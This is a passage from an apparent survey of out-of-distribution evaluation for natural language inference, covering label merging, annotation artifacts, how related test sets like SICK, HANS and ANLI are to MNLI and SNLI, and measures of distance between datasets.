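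Annotators of a single dataset may also follow different rules. ChaosNLI contains SNLI and MNLI pairs with 100 new labels each. The workers who labeled them were not explicitly told to assume that the premise and hypothesis describe the same event. Chen and colleagues examined 500 pairs from each corpus and judged that nearly half had ambiguous references. Workers chose neutral more often on those pairs.

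Chen and colleagues also conclude that ambiguous references cause disagreement, but their evidence is weak. They correlate the numbers of votes for two labels across pairs and read −1 as perfect agreement. Two pairs with votes of 60 to 40 and 40 to 60 would also give −1, though the workers are divided on both. For contradiction and neutral in SNLI, the correlation was −0.61 with ambiguous references and −0.23 without. By their reading, this would mean that workers agreed more when the reference was ambiguous.

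Accuracy is hard to interpret after a labelling-rule shift. Hupkes and colleagues note that if the same pair has one label in training and another in testing, it is unclear which answer counts as good generalization. One remedy they describe is to add the missing information to the input. For NLI, this could be a sentence stating whether the premise and hypothesis describe the same event. The two versions of the pair would then be different inputs, each with its own correct label, leaving only an input shift.

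### Two labels instead of three

Researchers test an SNLI or MNLI model on a two-label set such as RTE or HANS by merging its neutral and contradiction predictions into a single label, not-entailment. On a given set of pairs, merging the labels never lowers accuracy and usually raises it, because confusing neutral with contradiction no longer counts as an error.

On 100 pairs of each label, the model from the earlier example gets 95 entailments, 80 neutral pairs and 80 contradictions right, which is 85% of the 300 pairs. Suppose 27 of its 40 errors on the neutral and contradiction pairs confuse those two labels, and the other 13 are predictions of entailment. After those labels are merged, only the 13 errors and the five missed entailments still count. The same predictions are now right for 282 of the 300 pairs, or 94%.

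Merging the labels also makes guessing easier. Always choosing the most common label gets 33% of these pairs right with three labels and 67% with two. The model covers 77.5% of the distance between that baseline and a perfect score with three labels and 82% with two, so its nine-point gain shrinks to 4.5 points on this scale. Bowman and colleagues report two-label baselines of 66% for SNLI and 71% for SICK. A simple system that counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other scored 71.9% on SNLI, above the baseline, but 65.4% on SICK, below it.

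The method of merging neutral and contradiction into not-entailment can also change the predicted label. Suppose a model gives entailment a probability of 0.40, neutral 0.35 and contradiction 0.25. Its most probable label is entailment, but adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities gives 0.60 for not-entailment. Papers that merge labels should state the method.

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI and measured an accuracy of 90.1% on SNLI and 67.5% on RTE. They merged SNLI's three labels into two for RTE, but they also compare the 90.1% with accuracy on MNLI, so it is presumably a three-label score. If so, the 22.6-point gap understates the drop, because the SNLI score would be higher with two labels. Their RTE-trained model scored 75.1% on RTE and 82.0% on SNLI. Accuracy was higher on the OOD data,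 but always answering "not-entailment" would already give about 66% on SNLI.

In *GLUE-X*, Yang and colleagues require the training and test sets to have the same labels, so they test RTE models on two-label sets such as SciTail. Even then, the same label may cover different kinds of pairs. SciTail has no contradictions, while about half of the not-entailment pairs in a two-label version of SNLI would be contradictions.

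### Background and semantic features

Arora and colleagues classify shifts by which features of a text change. Background features, such as genre, are independent of the label, while semantic features carry information about it. In film reviews, "movie" would be a background feature and "best" a semantic one. If the test data consists of book reviews, "book" replaces "movie", but "best" still indicates a positive review. Arora and colleagues call this a background shift. Their examples of semantic shift mostly involve new classes, such as when a system that books flights receives a request for a meal voucher.

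Formally, they divide a representation of the text into a semantic part *φₛ(x)* and a background part *φ_b(x)*, and assume that

*p(x) = p(φₛ(x)) p(φ_b(x))*

*p(φ_b(x) | y) = p(φ_b(x))* for every label *y*

*p(φₛ(x) | y) ≠ p(φₛ(x))*

The first line means that the two parts are independent of each other. The second means that the background has the same distribution under every label, and the third that the semantic part does not. From these assumptions they derive

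*p(y | x) ∝ p(φ_b(x) | y) p(φₛ(x) | y) p(y) ∝ p(φₛ(x) | y) p(y)*

The background part cancels out because it is the same for every label, so a change of genre would not affect an ideal classifier's confidence.

The independence assumption comes from *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Ren and colleagues (2019) adopt it there "for simplicity" and warn that the two parts of an input are not always easy to separate. Separating them is particularly hard in NLI, where the label depends on a relation between two texts.

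Each SNLI caption has one hypothesis per label, so the distribution of premises is almost the same under every label. Premises therefore nearly meet the formal condition for a background feature, *p(premise | y) = p(premise)*. But the label still depends on the premise. For example, "There are animals outdoors" follows from a caption about dogs in a field and contradicts one about an empty field.

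The derivation fails here at its first step. Writing *p(x | y)* as a product requires the two parts to be independent among pairs *with the same label*, which the three assumptions above do not guarantee. A premise and its hypothesis are not independent among such pairs, because even a false statement about a photo of dogs is usually about the dogs.

The framework could still work if the semantic feature were the relation between premise and hypothesis, for example whether the hypothesis adds something that the premise leaves open. Arora and colleagues seem to mean something like this when they describe SNLI, MNLI and RTE as differing mainly in background, because the semantic features of the task are similar. But identifying that relation is the whole NLI task, so researchers can't simply measure it to compare two datasets.

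Topic words can also carry information about the label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the word "cat" is a sign of contradiction in SNLI, probably because many of the photos show dogs.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of shift can occur together, and they classify each pair of datasets by the more prominent one. Calling the move from SNLI to MNLI a background shift reasonably describes the main difference, but it does not establish that the formal conditions hold.

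### Cues whose link to the label changes

"Cat" is an annotation artifact, a pattern that dataset builders create by accident through the way they collect examples. Gururangan and colleagues measured the effect of such patterns with hypothesis-only classifiers like the one used to build MNLI-hard. The classifiers labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, 53.9% of matched MNLI pairs, and 52.3% of mismatched MNLI pairs. Always choosing the most common label would be correct about 35% of the time.

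The artifacts seem to come from shortcuts that workers took to write quickly. To write entailments, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", or deleted words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. Neutral hypotheses tend to be longer because workers added a purpose or a cause. Contradictions often contain a negation or the word "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity in a photo. The instructions may have encouraged some of these shortcuts, since their sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors" and their neutral example ended in "to catch a stick".

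Gururangan and colleagues describe artifacts as a problem with the sample, which has too many of certain kinds of example. The artifacts don't make any label wrong. A test set can therefore keep the same labelling rule, and even the same number of negations, but lack the link between negation and contradiction.

Suppose, for example, the three labels are equally common in training, and a negation appears in 24% of contradiction hypotheses but only 3% of entailment hypotheses and 3% of neutral ones. Overall, 10% of hypotheses have a negation, and 80% of those are contradictions. In the test set, 10% of the hypotheses under each label have one, so the overall frequency is still 10%, but only a third of the hypotheses with a negation are contradictions. A model that labels every hypothesis with a negation as a contradiction would be right on 80% of them in training and 33% in testing, which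 would lower its overall accuracy by nearly five points.

This is an input shift, because different pairs now contain the negations, but counting negations would not reveal it. A researcher has to measure the link itself. Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of

*p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label))*

In the example, this ratio falls from 2.4 to 1 for negation and contradiction, and a ratio of 1 means no link.

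The link between a cue and a label can also reverse. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing every contradiction with the word "no" from a dataset would leave the word mostly in entailments and neutral hypotheses, which would create a new artifact. MNLI-hard has a similar problem because the cues used by the hypothesis-only classifier that filtered its pairs point to the wrong labels. The classifier scores 0% on these pairs by construction, while random guessing would get about a third right.

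Researchers disagree about which cues count as spurious. Gardner and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in language understanding no single feature should predict the label, so any correlation between one feature and the label is an artifact. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that nearly every feature correlates with the label to some degree, and that correlation is a poor guide to whether changing the feature would change the label. Finding the correlations that matter requires knowledge of the task.

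*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the correct label from features that partly determine it, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. Negation in NLI is surely of the second kind, since deleting "not" from a hypothesis will often change the correct label. A model goes wrong when it treats negation as sufficient evidence of contradiction. This partial relevance also makes negation hard to place in Arora and colleagues' framework. They classify a stress test that adds "and false is not true" to every MNLI hypothesis as a background shift. The added words are irrelevant to the correct label, but "not" is informative in the training data.

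These links vary between real datasets too. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation correlates with contradiction in crowdsourced NLI data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites an experiment by Poliak and colleagues in which hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets.

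Testing a hypothesis-only model on a second dataset gives a rough idea of whether its cues still work there. Nie and colleagues trained one on ANLI, whose builders wanted to avoid such cues. It scored 51.0% on ANLI's first round and about 42% on the two later rounds. It also scored 47.0% on SNLI and more than 50% on MNLI, so some of the cues work on those datasets too.

The link between a hypothesis's wording and its label can be stronger when a language model writes the hypothesis than when a person does. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a BERT classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses alone correctly labeled 72% of SNLI's evaluation pairs and 88% of pairs whose hypotheses GPT-4 wrote. A model that sees both premise and hypothesis but relies on the same cues could therefore score higher on the GPT-4 data than on SNLI without being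 any better at inference.

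## Degrees of relatedness between datasets

Almost any second NLI dataset differs from MNLI or SNLI, but some differ far more than others. One way to order test sets is by how much they share of the procedure that produced the training data. For a model trained on MNLI, the order from closest to farthest is roughly this:

| Test data | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out split: matched MNLI | Sources, instructions and labels | Only which pairs happen to be in the sample |
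| New genre, same collection: mismatched MNLI | Method and labels, with small adjustments to the instructions | The genre of the premises |
| New source, similar protocol: SNLI | Workers write one hypothesis for each of the same three labels | The premises are photo captions |
| Same task, different protocol: RTE, SciTail, SICK | The question of whether one sentence follows from another | The sources, the way of making pairs, and often the set of labels |
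| Tasks recast as NLI: FEVER-NLI, WNLI, QNLI | Two texts with NLI-style labels | The problem that the examples originally posed |
| Another task: PAWS | Two texts and a label | The relation that the label describes |

For a model trained on SNLI, the two corpora change places, and there is no new-genre step because all of SNLI's premises are captions.

RTE, SciTail and SICK have the same task as MNLI, but their sentence pairs were made differently. *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) calls MNLI "human elicited" because workers wrote its hypotheses to fit a label, and calls the other three "human judged" because people labelled existing pairs. These three are therefore less likely to contain the shortcuts that workers take when they write to a label.

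A third group, which Zhang and colleagues call "automatically recast", consists of examples from other tasks rewritten as premise and hypothesis. These sets differ considerably in how far they are from MNLI. FEVER's three verdicts on a claim correspond closely to the NLI labels. When Nie and colleagues added FEVER-NLI to a training set of SNLI and MNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy barely changed, going from 90.8% to 90.6% on matched MNLI and from 92.6% to 92.7% on SNLI. WNLI also keeps the entailment relation, since the hypothesis follows only if it replaces the pronoun with the right noun, but every pair depends on resolving a pronoun. QNLI is harder to defend as NLI because its second text is a question, which is neither true nor false and so cannot literally follow from anything.

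PAWS belongs to another task, paraphrase identification. In the part that Utama and colleagues use, each pair consists of two questions with highly overlapping words, and most pairs are not duplicates. Duplication is symmetric, whereas a premise can entail a hypothesis that does not entail it. Testing an NLI model on PAWS therefore requires a rule for converting the labels, such as counting two texts as duplicates if each entails the other. Utama and colleagues don't need such a rule because the models they test on PAWS were trained on the same task, using other question pairs.

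### Near and far OOD

Near OOD data, such as mismatched MNLI, has the same task and labels as the training data but mainly different texts. In far OOD data, such as PAWS, the task itself changes. The boundary between near and far is a convention.

One reason is that the properties in the table can vary separately. SICK's sentences describe images and videos, so they are more similar to SNLI's sentences than MNLI's government reports are. But SNLI shares its construction method with MNLI, not SICK. Which of the two is closer to SNLI depends on whether text or method matters more, and the order above puts method first.

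The boundary also depends on what else a study includes. SNLI looks far away when compared with MNLI's genres, but near when compared with film reviews, which Hendrycks and colleagues paired with SNLI in their detection experiments. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* excludes inputs from other tasks because users usually know what a system is for. A numerical distance would make the order more precise, but someone would still have to choose the threshold. Naming the difference between datasets, for example "same task, different protocol", is more informative than calling a dataset near or far.

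### Accuracy across MNLI's genres

The smallest step beyond a held-out split is a change of genre. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa separately on each of MNLI's five training genres and tested every model on all five. Its accuracy, in percent, was:

| Trained on | Fiction | Government | *Slate* | Telephone | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 86.1 | 87.0 | 82.2 | 84.0 | 84.3 |
| Government | 82.8 | 88.4 | 82.0 | 82.8 | 84.1 |
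| *Slate* | 84.3 | 87.8 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 84.6 |
| Telephone | 82.5 | 85.9 | 80.6 | 85.7 | 82.5 |
| Travel | 81.3 | 87.4 | 80.8 | 82.2 | 86.7 |

Reading along a row gives the usual accuracy gap, which can mislead because some genres are harder than others. *Slate* is the hardest for nearly every model in the table, and government documents are the easiest. So although the model trained on *Slate* did better on all four other genres than on *Slate* itself, this doesn't mean that unfamiliar text helped it.

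Reading down a column removes this problem because the test pairs stay the same and only the training genre changes. In every column, the model trained on the test genre scored highest, beating the other four by an average of 2.2 points. Each score has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance, but all 20 are in the same direction. Genre therefore seems to matter a little within MNLI. Hendrycks and colleagues found no measurable effect when they compared one model's scores across genres, but that comparison also depends on how hard each genre is.

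### Accuracy across datasets

In their 2019 workshop paper *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Aarne Talman and Stergios Chatzikyriakidis tested larger differences between datasets. They used six models of three kinds. BiLSTM-max and HBMP turn each sentence into a vector before comparing the two. ESIM and KIM compare the sentences word by word, and KIM also uses the lexical database WordNet. BERT-base and ESIM with ELMo include a pretrained language model. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained each model on SNLI, on MNLI and on both together, then tested it on SNLI, matched MNLI and SICK.

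Accuracy fell in every combination where the test set came from another corpus, by between 3.6 and 33.7 points and by 24.9 on average. Three of the models scored as follows, in percent:

| Trained on | Tested on | BiLSTM-max | ESIM | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 86.1 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 55.7 | 59.2 | 75.5 |
| SNLI | SICK | 54.5 | 54.3 | 56.9 |
| MNLI | MNLI | 73.1 | 76.8 | 84.0 |
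| MNLI | SNLI | 63.8 | 66.4 | 80.4 |
| MNLI | SICK | 54.1 | 47.9 | 55.0 |

Transfer between SNLI and MNLI hurts BERT about equally in both directions when the test set is held fixed. BERT scored 10.0 points lower on SNLI's test pairs when trained on MNLI instead of SNLI, and 8.5 points lower on MNLI's pairs when trained on SNLI instead of MNLI. BERT trained on MNLI dropped only 3.6 points when tested on SNLI instead of MNLI, while BERT trained on SNLI dropped 14.9 points when tested on MNLI instead of SNLI, mostly because MNLI's test set is harder.

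Arora and colleagues' results allow the same comparison for RoBERTa, which scored 9.7 points lower on SNLI and 6.9 points lower on MNLI when trained on the other corpus. These drops are several times the 2.2 points for a change of genre, so changing corpus is a larger shift than changing genre. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found the drop between the two corpora surprising and wondered whether the corpora contain different annotation artifacts.

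SICK was the hardest test for all six models. The highest accuracy was 59.1%, which BERT reached after training on SNLI and MNLI together. Always answering "neutral" would score about 57%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had chosen the three corpora partly to separate the effects of genre and construction method. SNLI shares its method with MNLI and roughly its genre with SICK. Every model trained on SNLI did worse on SICK than on MNLI, so sharing a genre with the training data helped less than sharing a method.

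The comparison is confounded, however, because SICK also uses a narrower definition of contradiction than SNLI. In one SICK pair, a child is running over fallen leaves in the premise and lying on a road covered with dead leaves in the hypothesis. BERT predicted contradiction, which fits SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same scene, but SICK's label is neutral. Some of the apparent failure therefore comes from a shift in the labelling rule, and a model that had learned SNLI's rule perfectly would still lose points on SICK.

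*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) still cites the 2019 experiment as evidence that BERT has trouble generalizing to new kinds of inference. That holds for BERT-base, but it is a poor guide to current models. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026), the language model Qwen3.8-27B labelled 88.9% of matched MNLI and 91.3% of RTE correctly without fine-tuning on either. BERT-base scored 84.0% on MNLI after training on it.

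#### The 14-dataset benchmark

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues combined 14 test sets into one benchmark for models trained on SNLI. Two are the matched and mismatched parts of MNLI, eight are human-judged (including SICK, SciTail and RTE), and four are recast (including WNLI). The benchmark score is the plain average of the 14 accuracies. For most two-label sets, Zhang and colleagues added the model's scores for neutral and contradiction to get a score for not-entailment. For SciTail, which has no contradictions, they dropped the contradiction score and rescaled the other two.

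| System | SNLI | Average of 14 sets |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 32.8 | 47.1 |
| Hypothesis only | 66.9 | 45.8 |
| Random forest, 19 hand-made features | 54.0 | 53.2 |
| LSTM | 72.7 | 49.0 |
| ESIM | 87.5 | 56.0 |
| BERT-base | 90.6 | 62.2 |

BERT scored highest of the nine neural models on the benchmark and was the only one above 60%. Its score was 28.4 points lower than on SNLI, and this understates the problem because guessing is easier on the benchmark's 14 datasets, several of which have only two labels. BERT beat the baseline of always choosing the most common label by 57.8 points on SNLI but by only 15.1 points on the benchmark. Three of the neural models did worse on the benchmark than the random forest, which used simple features such as word overlap scores. The hypothesis-only model scored twice the baseline on SNLI but below it on the benchmark, so SNLI's hypothesis cues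 did not help on average.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an average over many datasets is more trustworthy than a result on any one of them, because datasets with different origins are unlikely to share the same biases. This is a good reason to use several test sets, but their average mixes three steps of the order above, so it cannot show which step a model fails on. It also gives WNLI as much weight as SICK. The 14 sets were not entirely new to the models either, because Zhang and colleagues used held-back parts of them to decide when to stop training, which presumably raised the scores somewhat.

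A less closely related test set is not always harder, and training on the most closely related data is not always best. Arora and colleagues' RoBERTa model scored 76.5% on RTE when trained on MNLI and 75.1% when trained on RTE itself. The difference is within sampling error, but MNLI was at least as useful as RTE's own training data, probably because RTE has only about 2,500 training pairs.

New text can be easier for models than an existing test set. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) collected sentences that had appeared on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026 and had two language models write hypotheses under MNLI's instructions. All eight models tested labelled at least 98% of the 168 resulting pairs correctly, well above their scores on MNLI. Much of this is due to selection. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept a pair only if every human label matched the intended one and nobody had flagged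 a problem, which removed the doubtful cases that ordinary test sets contain.

### Why challenge sets do not fit on the line

The order above depends on how people made the data. For a challenge set, researchers instead start from a weakness they suspect or have observed in models and look for examples that expose it. The texts in such a set can be very close to the training data, and models can still score very low on them. The Stress Test, HANS and ANLI show this in different ways.

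#### The Stress Test

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, began by reading samples of the errors that one of the best MNLI models of the time had made. On matched MNLI, 29% of the errors seemed to come from word overlap: the model predicted entailment because the sentences shared many words, or neutral because they shared few. Another 13% involved a negation that made the model predict contradiction. They then built six tests, each around one kind of error:

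- Word overlap: the hypothesis gets the ending "and true is true".
- Negation: the hypothesis gets the ending "and false is not true".
- Length mismatch: the premise gets "and true is true" five times.
- Spelling error: one word contains a mistake, such as "teh" for "the".
- Antonymy: the hypothesis copies the premise but replaces one word with its opposite. "I love the Cinderella story" becomes "I hate the Cinderella story", with the label contradiction.
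- Numerical reasoning: the premise comes from an algebra problem, and the hypothesis changes a number or adds "more than" or "less than". If Tim has 350 pounds of cement, it follows that he has less than 750.

The added endings should not change the correct label, but three annotators relabelled samples to check that the odd wording had not confused people as well. They agreed with the original label on 91% of the word-overlap pairs and 85% of the length pairs, similar to the agreement on ordinary MNLI. The antonym labels are less reliable, and about one in seven is doubtful, because at least two of the three annotators accepted "contradiction" for 86% of a sample of 100.

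The model whose errors Naik and colleagues had studied scored 74.2% on matched MNLI. Its score fell to 47.2% with "and true is true" added to the end of each hypothesis, and to 39.5% with "and false is not true" added instead. On the antonym examples, for which the correct answer was always "contradiction", it scored 15.1%.

Stronger models scored higher, but their scores varied between tests. Nie and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER-NLI. It scored 90.6% on matched MNLI, 88.0% on the length test and 86.2% on the spelling test, but only 67.9% on word overlap and 61.9% on negation.

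The word-overlap test is closer to MNLI in origin than a new genre is, because it consists of MNLI's own development pairs plus four words that add no information. Yet those words lowered this RoBERTa's score by almost 23 points, about ten times as much as a change of genre lowered the smaller RoBERTa's score in Arora and colleagues' experiment. A single scale from near to far therefore cannot account for both results.

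#### HANS

McCoy and colleagues built HANS around three rules of thumb that often give the right answer in MNLI but are not valid reasoning:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This wrongly makes "The doctor was paid by the actor" entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken string of its words. This wrongly makes "The doctor near the actor danced" entail "The actor danced".
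- Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it. This wrongly makes "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entail "The artist slept".

The rules are nested, since every constituent is a subsequence and every subsequence consists of words from the premise. McCoy and colleagues expected models to learn these rules because MNLI's training data contains so little evidence against them. They counted 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the contradicting pairs, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could learn an exception for negation and otherwise keep the rule.

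For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it fails, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. One template pairs the premise "The N₁ P the N₂ V" with the hypothesis "The N₂ V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. They chose words to make every sentence plausible, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis because it sounded absurd. Where a template depended on how a verb behaves, they used only verbs that appear in the necessary constructions at least 50 times in MNLI's training data. They gave HANS two labels because neutral and contradiction were often hard to tell apart in its pairs.

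HANS can be considered far from MNLI because its sentences are generated from a few templates with a small vocabulary of doctors, actors and lawyers. The result is text that nobody would write, and half of the pairs are entailments. Arora and colleagues classify HANS as mainly a background shift for this reason, and the two datasets are easy to tell apart using a language model tuned on MNLI. But HANS can also be considered close to MNLI, because it tests the same relation with short sentences and verbs that were in the model's training data.

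The original results suggest that unfamiliar text is not the main problem. McCoy and colleagues tested four MNLI models, including BERT-base. All four were almost always right when the answer was entailment, but most of their scores were below 10% when it was not. Both halves of HANS have the same artificial style and vocabulary, so style cannot explain this gap. A preference for entailment when the words overlap explains both results. Scores also varied widely among the non-entailment cases. BERT got 39% right when the hypothesis rearranged people joined by "and", but 0% when it swapped the subject and object.

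Models with similar MNLI scores can score very differently on HANS. Utama and colleagues report 61.1% for BERT-base and *UNMASK* (2026) reports 52.4%, although both models scored about 84% on matched MNLI. Answering "entailment" every time would give 50%. *UNMASK*'s method for finding and suppressing misleading cues raised its HANS score to 63.8%. On the non-entailment pairs for the lexical overlap rule, the method raised accuracy from 9.5% to 54.3%, but the 54.3% is an average of three training runs that varied a great deal. These results are for a model from 2018, so they are weak evidence of how current large models would do on HANS.

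#### ANLI

McCoy and colleagues included in HANS every pair their templates generated, whether or not a model got it wrong. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to find weaknesses in NLI models and data, nevertheless lists HANS under adversarial evaluation. ANLI is adversarial in a stricter sense, because its test set contains only pairs that fooled a particular model.

A worker received a premise and a target label and wrote a hypothesis to fit. The model then predicted a label, and the worker saw the probability it gave to each one. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. If it was wrong, the worker explained why it might have failed, and two other people checked the label, with a third to break ties. The development and test sets contain only pairs that passed this check. Nie and colleagues ran three rounds:

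| Round | Model to fool | Its NLI training data | Source of the premises | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-Large | SNLI, MNLI | Wikipedia | 1,000 |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER-NLI, round 1 | Wikipedia | 1,000 |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models | The same, plus round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, formal speech, how-to articles, RTE | 1,200 |

ANLI selects examples as MNLI-hard does, but with a full NLI model in place of the hypothesis-only classifier, so the test distribution depends on which model the workers had to fool. BERT-Large scored 0% on round 1 because the test pairs were chosen from those it got wrong. RoBERTa, trained on the same SNLI and MNLI data, scored 47.6% on these pairs. In rounds 2 and 3, where workers had tried to fool RoBERTa, BERT scored higher, with 28.9% and 28.8% against RoBERTa's 25.4% and 22.1%, although RoBERTa is the stronger model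 on both SNLI and MNLI. A distance between MNLI's texts and ANLI's would be the same for both models, so it could not explain why their order changes.

The kinds of inference in ANLI also changed as the models did. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2022), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, had an expert classify all 3,200 development pairs. Inferences involved numbers, often dates and ages, in 40.8% of round 1, 38.5% of round 2 and 20.3% of round 3. Workers had found that numbers fooled the first model, and later models had trained on those examples. The new sources in round 3 probably also contributed, since the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles contain many dates. The expert disagreed with only 2% to 3% of the labels, so wrong labels are not a major reason for the low scores.

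ANLI's premises differ from MNLI's in that they are passages of several sentences, many of them from Wikipedia, and MNLI has no encyclopedia genre. But Williams, Thrush and Kiela point out that, apart from the model, the method is much like that of SNLI and MNLI, with untrained workers writing a hypothesis for one of the same three labels. By the order above, ANLI would belong with SNLI, as a new source with a similar protocol.

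Transfer in the other direction suggests that this is about right. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on ANLI's 162,865 training pairs, and it scored 86.3% on matched MNLI and 83.5% on SNLI. RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 31.1% on ANLI, slightly below chance. If the texts or the labelling rules were very far apart, training on ANLI would hardly prepare a model so well for MNLI. Unlike the test pairs, ANLI's training pairs include those that the target model labelled correctly, which were the large majority in every round. In the strict sense, then, ANLI's test set is OOD even for a model trained on ANLI. The test pairs are distinguished more by the target models' failure to label them correctly than by their difference from those models' training data.

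ANLI also lacks many of the cues that help on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all nouns from both datasets, which deletes much of what a person would need to judge the pairs. Systems that answer without first reasoning kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI.

Workers chose ANLI's examples to fool models from 2018 and 2019, and newer models do much better on them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report average scores over the three rounds of 75.2% for Qwen3.8-27B and 77.9% for Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers. Qwen scored higher on MNLI, at 88.9%, but Grok scored lower, at 71.8%, so ANLI was no harder than MNLI for Grok. Grok's results come from just 400 items per task, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

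## Measuring the distance between two datasets

The order of relatedness above depends on how people made each dataset, whereas a numerical distance compares the texts themselves. To compute one, a researcher must choose how to turn the texts into numbers and how to compare the two resulting collections. The usual measures don't use labels, so researchers can apply them before anyone has annotated the test data, but the measures can't detect a labelling-rule shift.

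### Word counts

The simplest input is the frequency of each word. Let *P(w)* be the share of word *w* in the training texts and *Q(w)* its share in the test texts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

*KL(P‖Q) = Σ_w P(w) log₂ (P(w) / Q(w))*

This has no finite value if any word occurs in *P* but never in *Q*, which is nearly always the case with real text. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with their average, *M = (P + Q)/2*:

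*JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)*

The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the Jensen–Shannon distance. Both range from 0, for texts with identical word frequencies, to 1, for texts with no words in common. *Data Selection Strategies for Multi-Domain Sentiment Analysis* (2017) calls the divergence one of the most frequently used measures of domain similarity.

Suppose, for example, that every text is a single word. Half of the training texts are "man" and half are "dog", while half of the test texts are "man" and half are "statute". *M* then gives "man" a probability of ½ and the other two words ¼ each, so

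*KL(P‖M) = ½ log₂(½ ÷ ½) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 0 + ½ = ½*

*KL(Q‖M)* is also ½. The divergence is therefore ½ and the distance is √½, or 0.71. Replacing "statute" with "puppy" gives the same result, because the formula treats any two different words as equally different.

Word counts also contain no information about how a premise relates to its hypothesis. If someone shuffled SNLI's hypotheses so that each premise got one written for another photo, many of the correct labels would change. Every word count would stay the same, so the distance between the original and shuffled datasets would be zero. Common ways of preparing the counts can also remove words that matter a great deal in NLI. *Domain Divergences* (Kashyap, Hazarika et al., 2020), a survey of distance measures, removed stop words and kept the 10,000 most frequent remaining words. Lists of stop words often include "no" and "not".

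### Embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, ideally so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings *u* and *v* is

*cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)*

The cosine similarity between the embedding vectors of two texts is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Averaging it over all pairs of texts, one from each dataset, gives a similarity score for the two datasets. BOSS, a 2023 benchmark, uses similarity between datasets to select its test sets.

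For embeddings of length 1, this average equals the dot product of the two datasets' mean vectors, so a varied dataset can be less similar to itself than to another dataset. For example, if half of a dataset's texts have the embedding (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), its average similarity to itself is 0.5. Its average similarity to a dataset whose texts all lie halfway between those directions is 0.71.

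The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels:

*W(P, Q) = min_γ Σ_{x,y} ‖x − y‖ γ(x, y)*

Here *γ(x, y)* is the amount moved from *x* to *y*, and the plan *γ* must use up all of *P* and produce exactly *Q*. In the one-word example, suppose an embedding places "man" at 0 on a line, "dog" at 4, "puppy" at 5 and "statute" at 10. The probability on "man" can stay where it is. Moving the probability of ½ on "dog" to "statute" gives a distance of ½ × 6 = 3, while moving it to "puppy" gives a distance of ½ × 1 = 0.5.

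The Wasserstein distance reflects only the differences that the embedding captures. If a sentence and its negation have nearly the same embedding, replacing one with the other barely changes the distance but can reverse the label. Two random samples from the same dataset also have a positive distance, which shrinks as the samples grow, so the distance between two datasets is hard to interpret without that baseline.

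*MAUVE* (2021), by Pillutla and colleagues, introduced a score for comparing machine-written text with human text. It groups embeddings into clusters and uses the share of each dataset's texts in each cluster as *P* and *Q*. For every *λ* between 0 and 1, it forms the mixture *R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q* and plots the point

*( exp(−c KL(Q‖R_λ)), exp(−c KL(P‖R_λ)) )*

where *c* is a positive constant. The score is the area under the resulting curve. It is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions that hardly overlap. Differences within a cluster do not count, so if "dog" and "puppy" fall into the same cluster, the training texts and the "puppy" test texts score 1.

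### A classifier that separates the datasets

Another approach is to train a classifier to guess which of the two datasets a text comes from. If its error on held-out texts is *e*, with equally many texts from each dataset, the proxy A-distance is

*d = 2(1 − 2e)*

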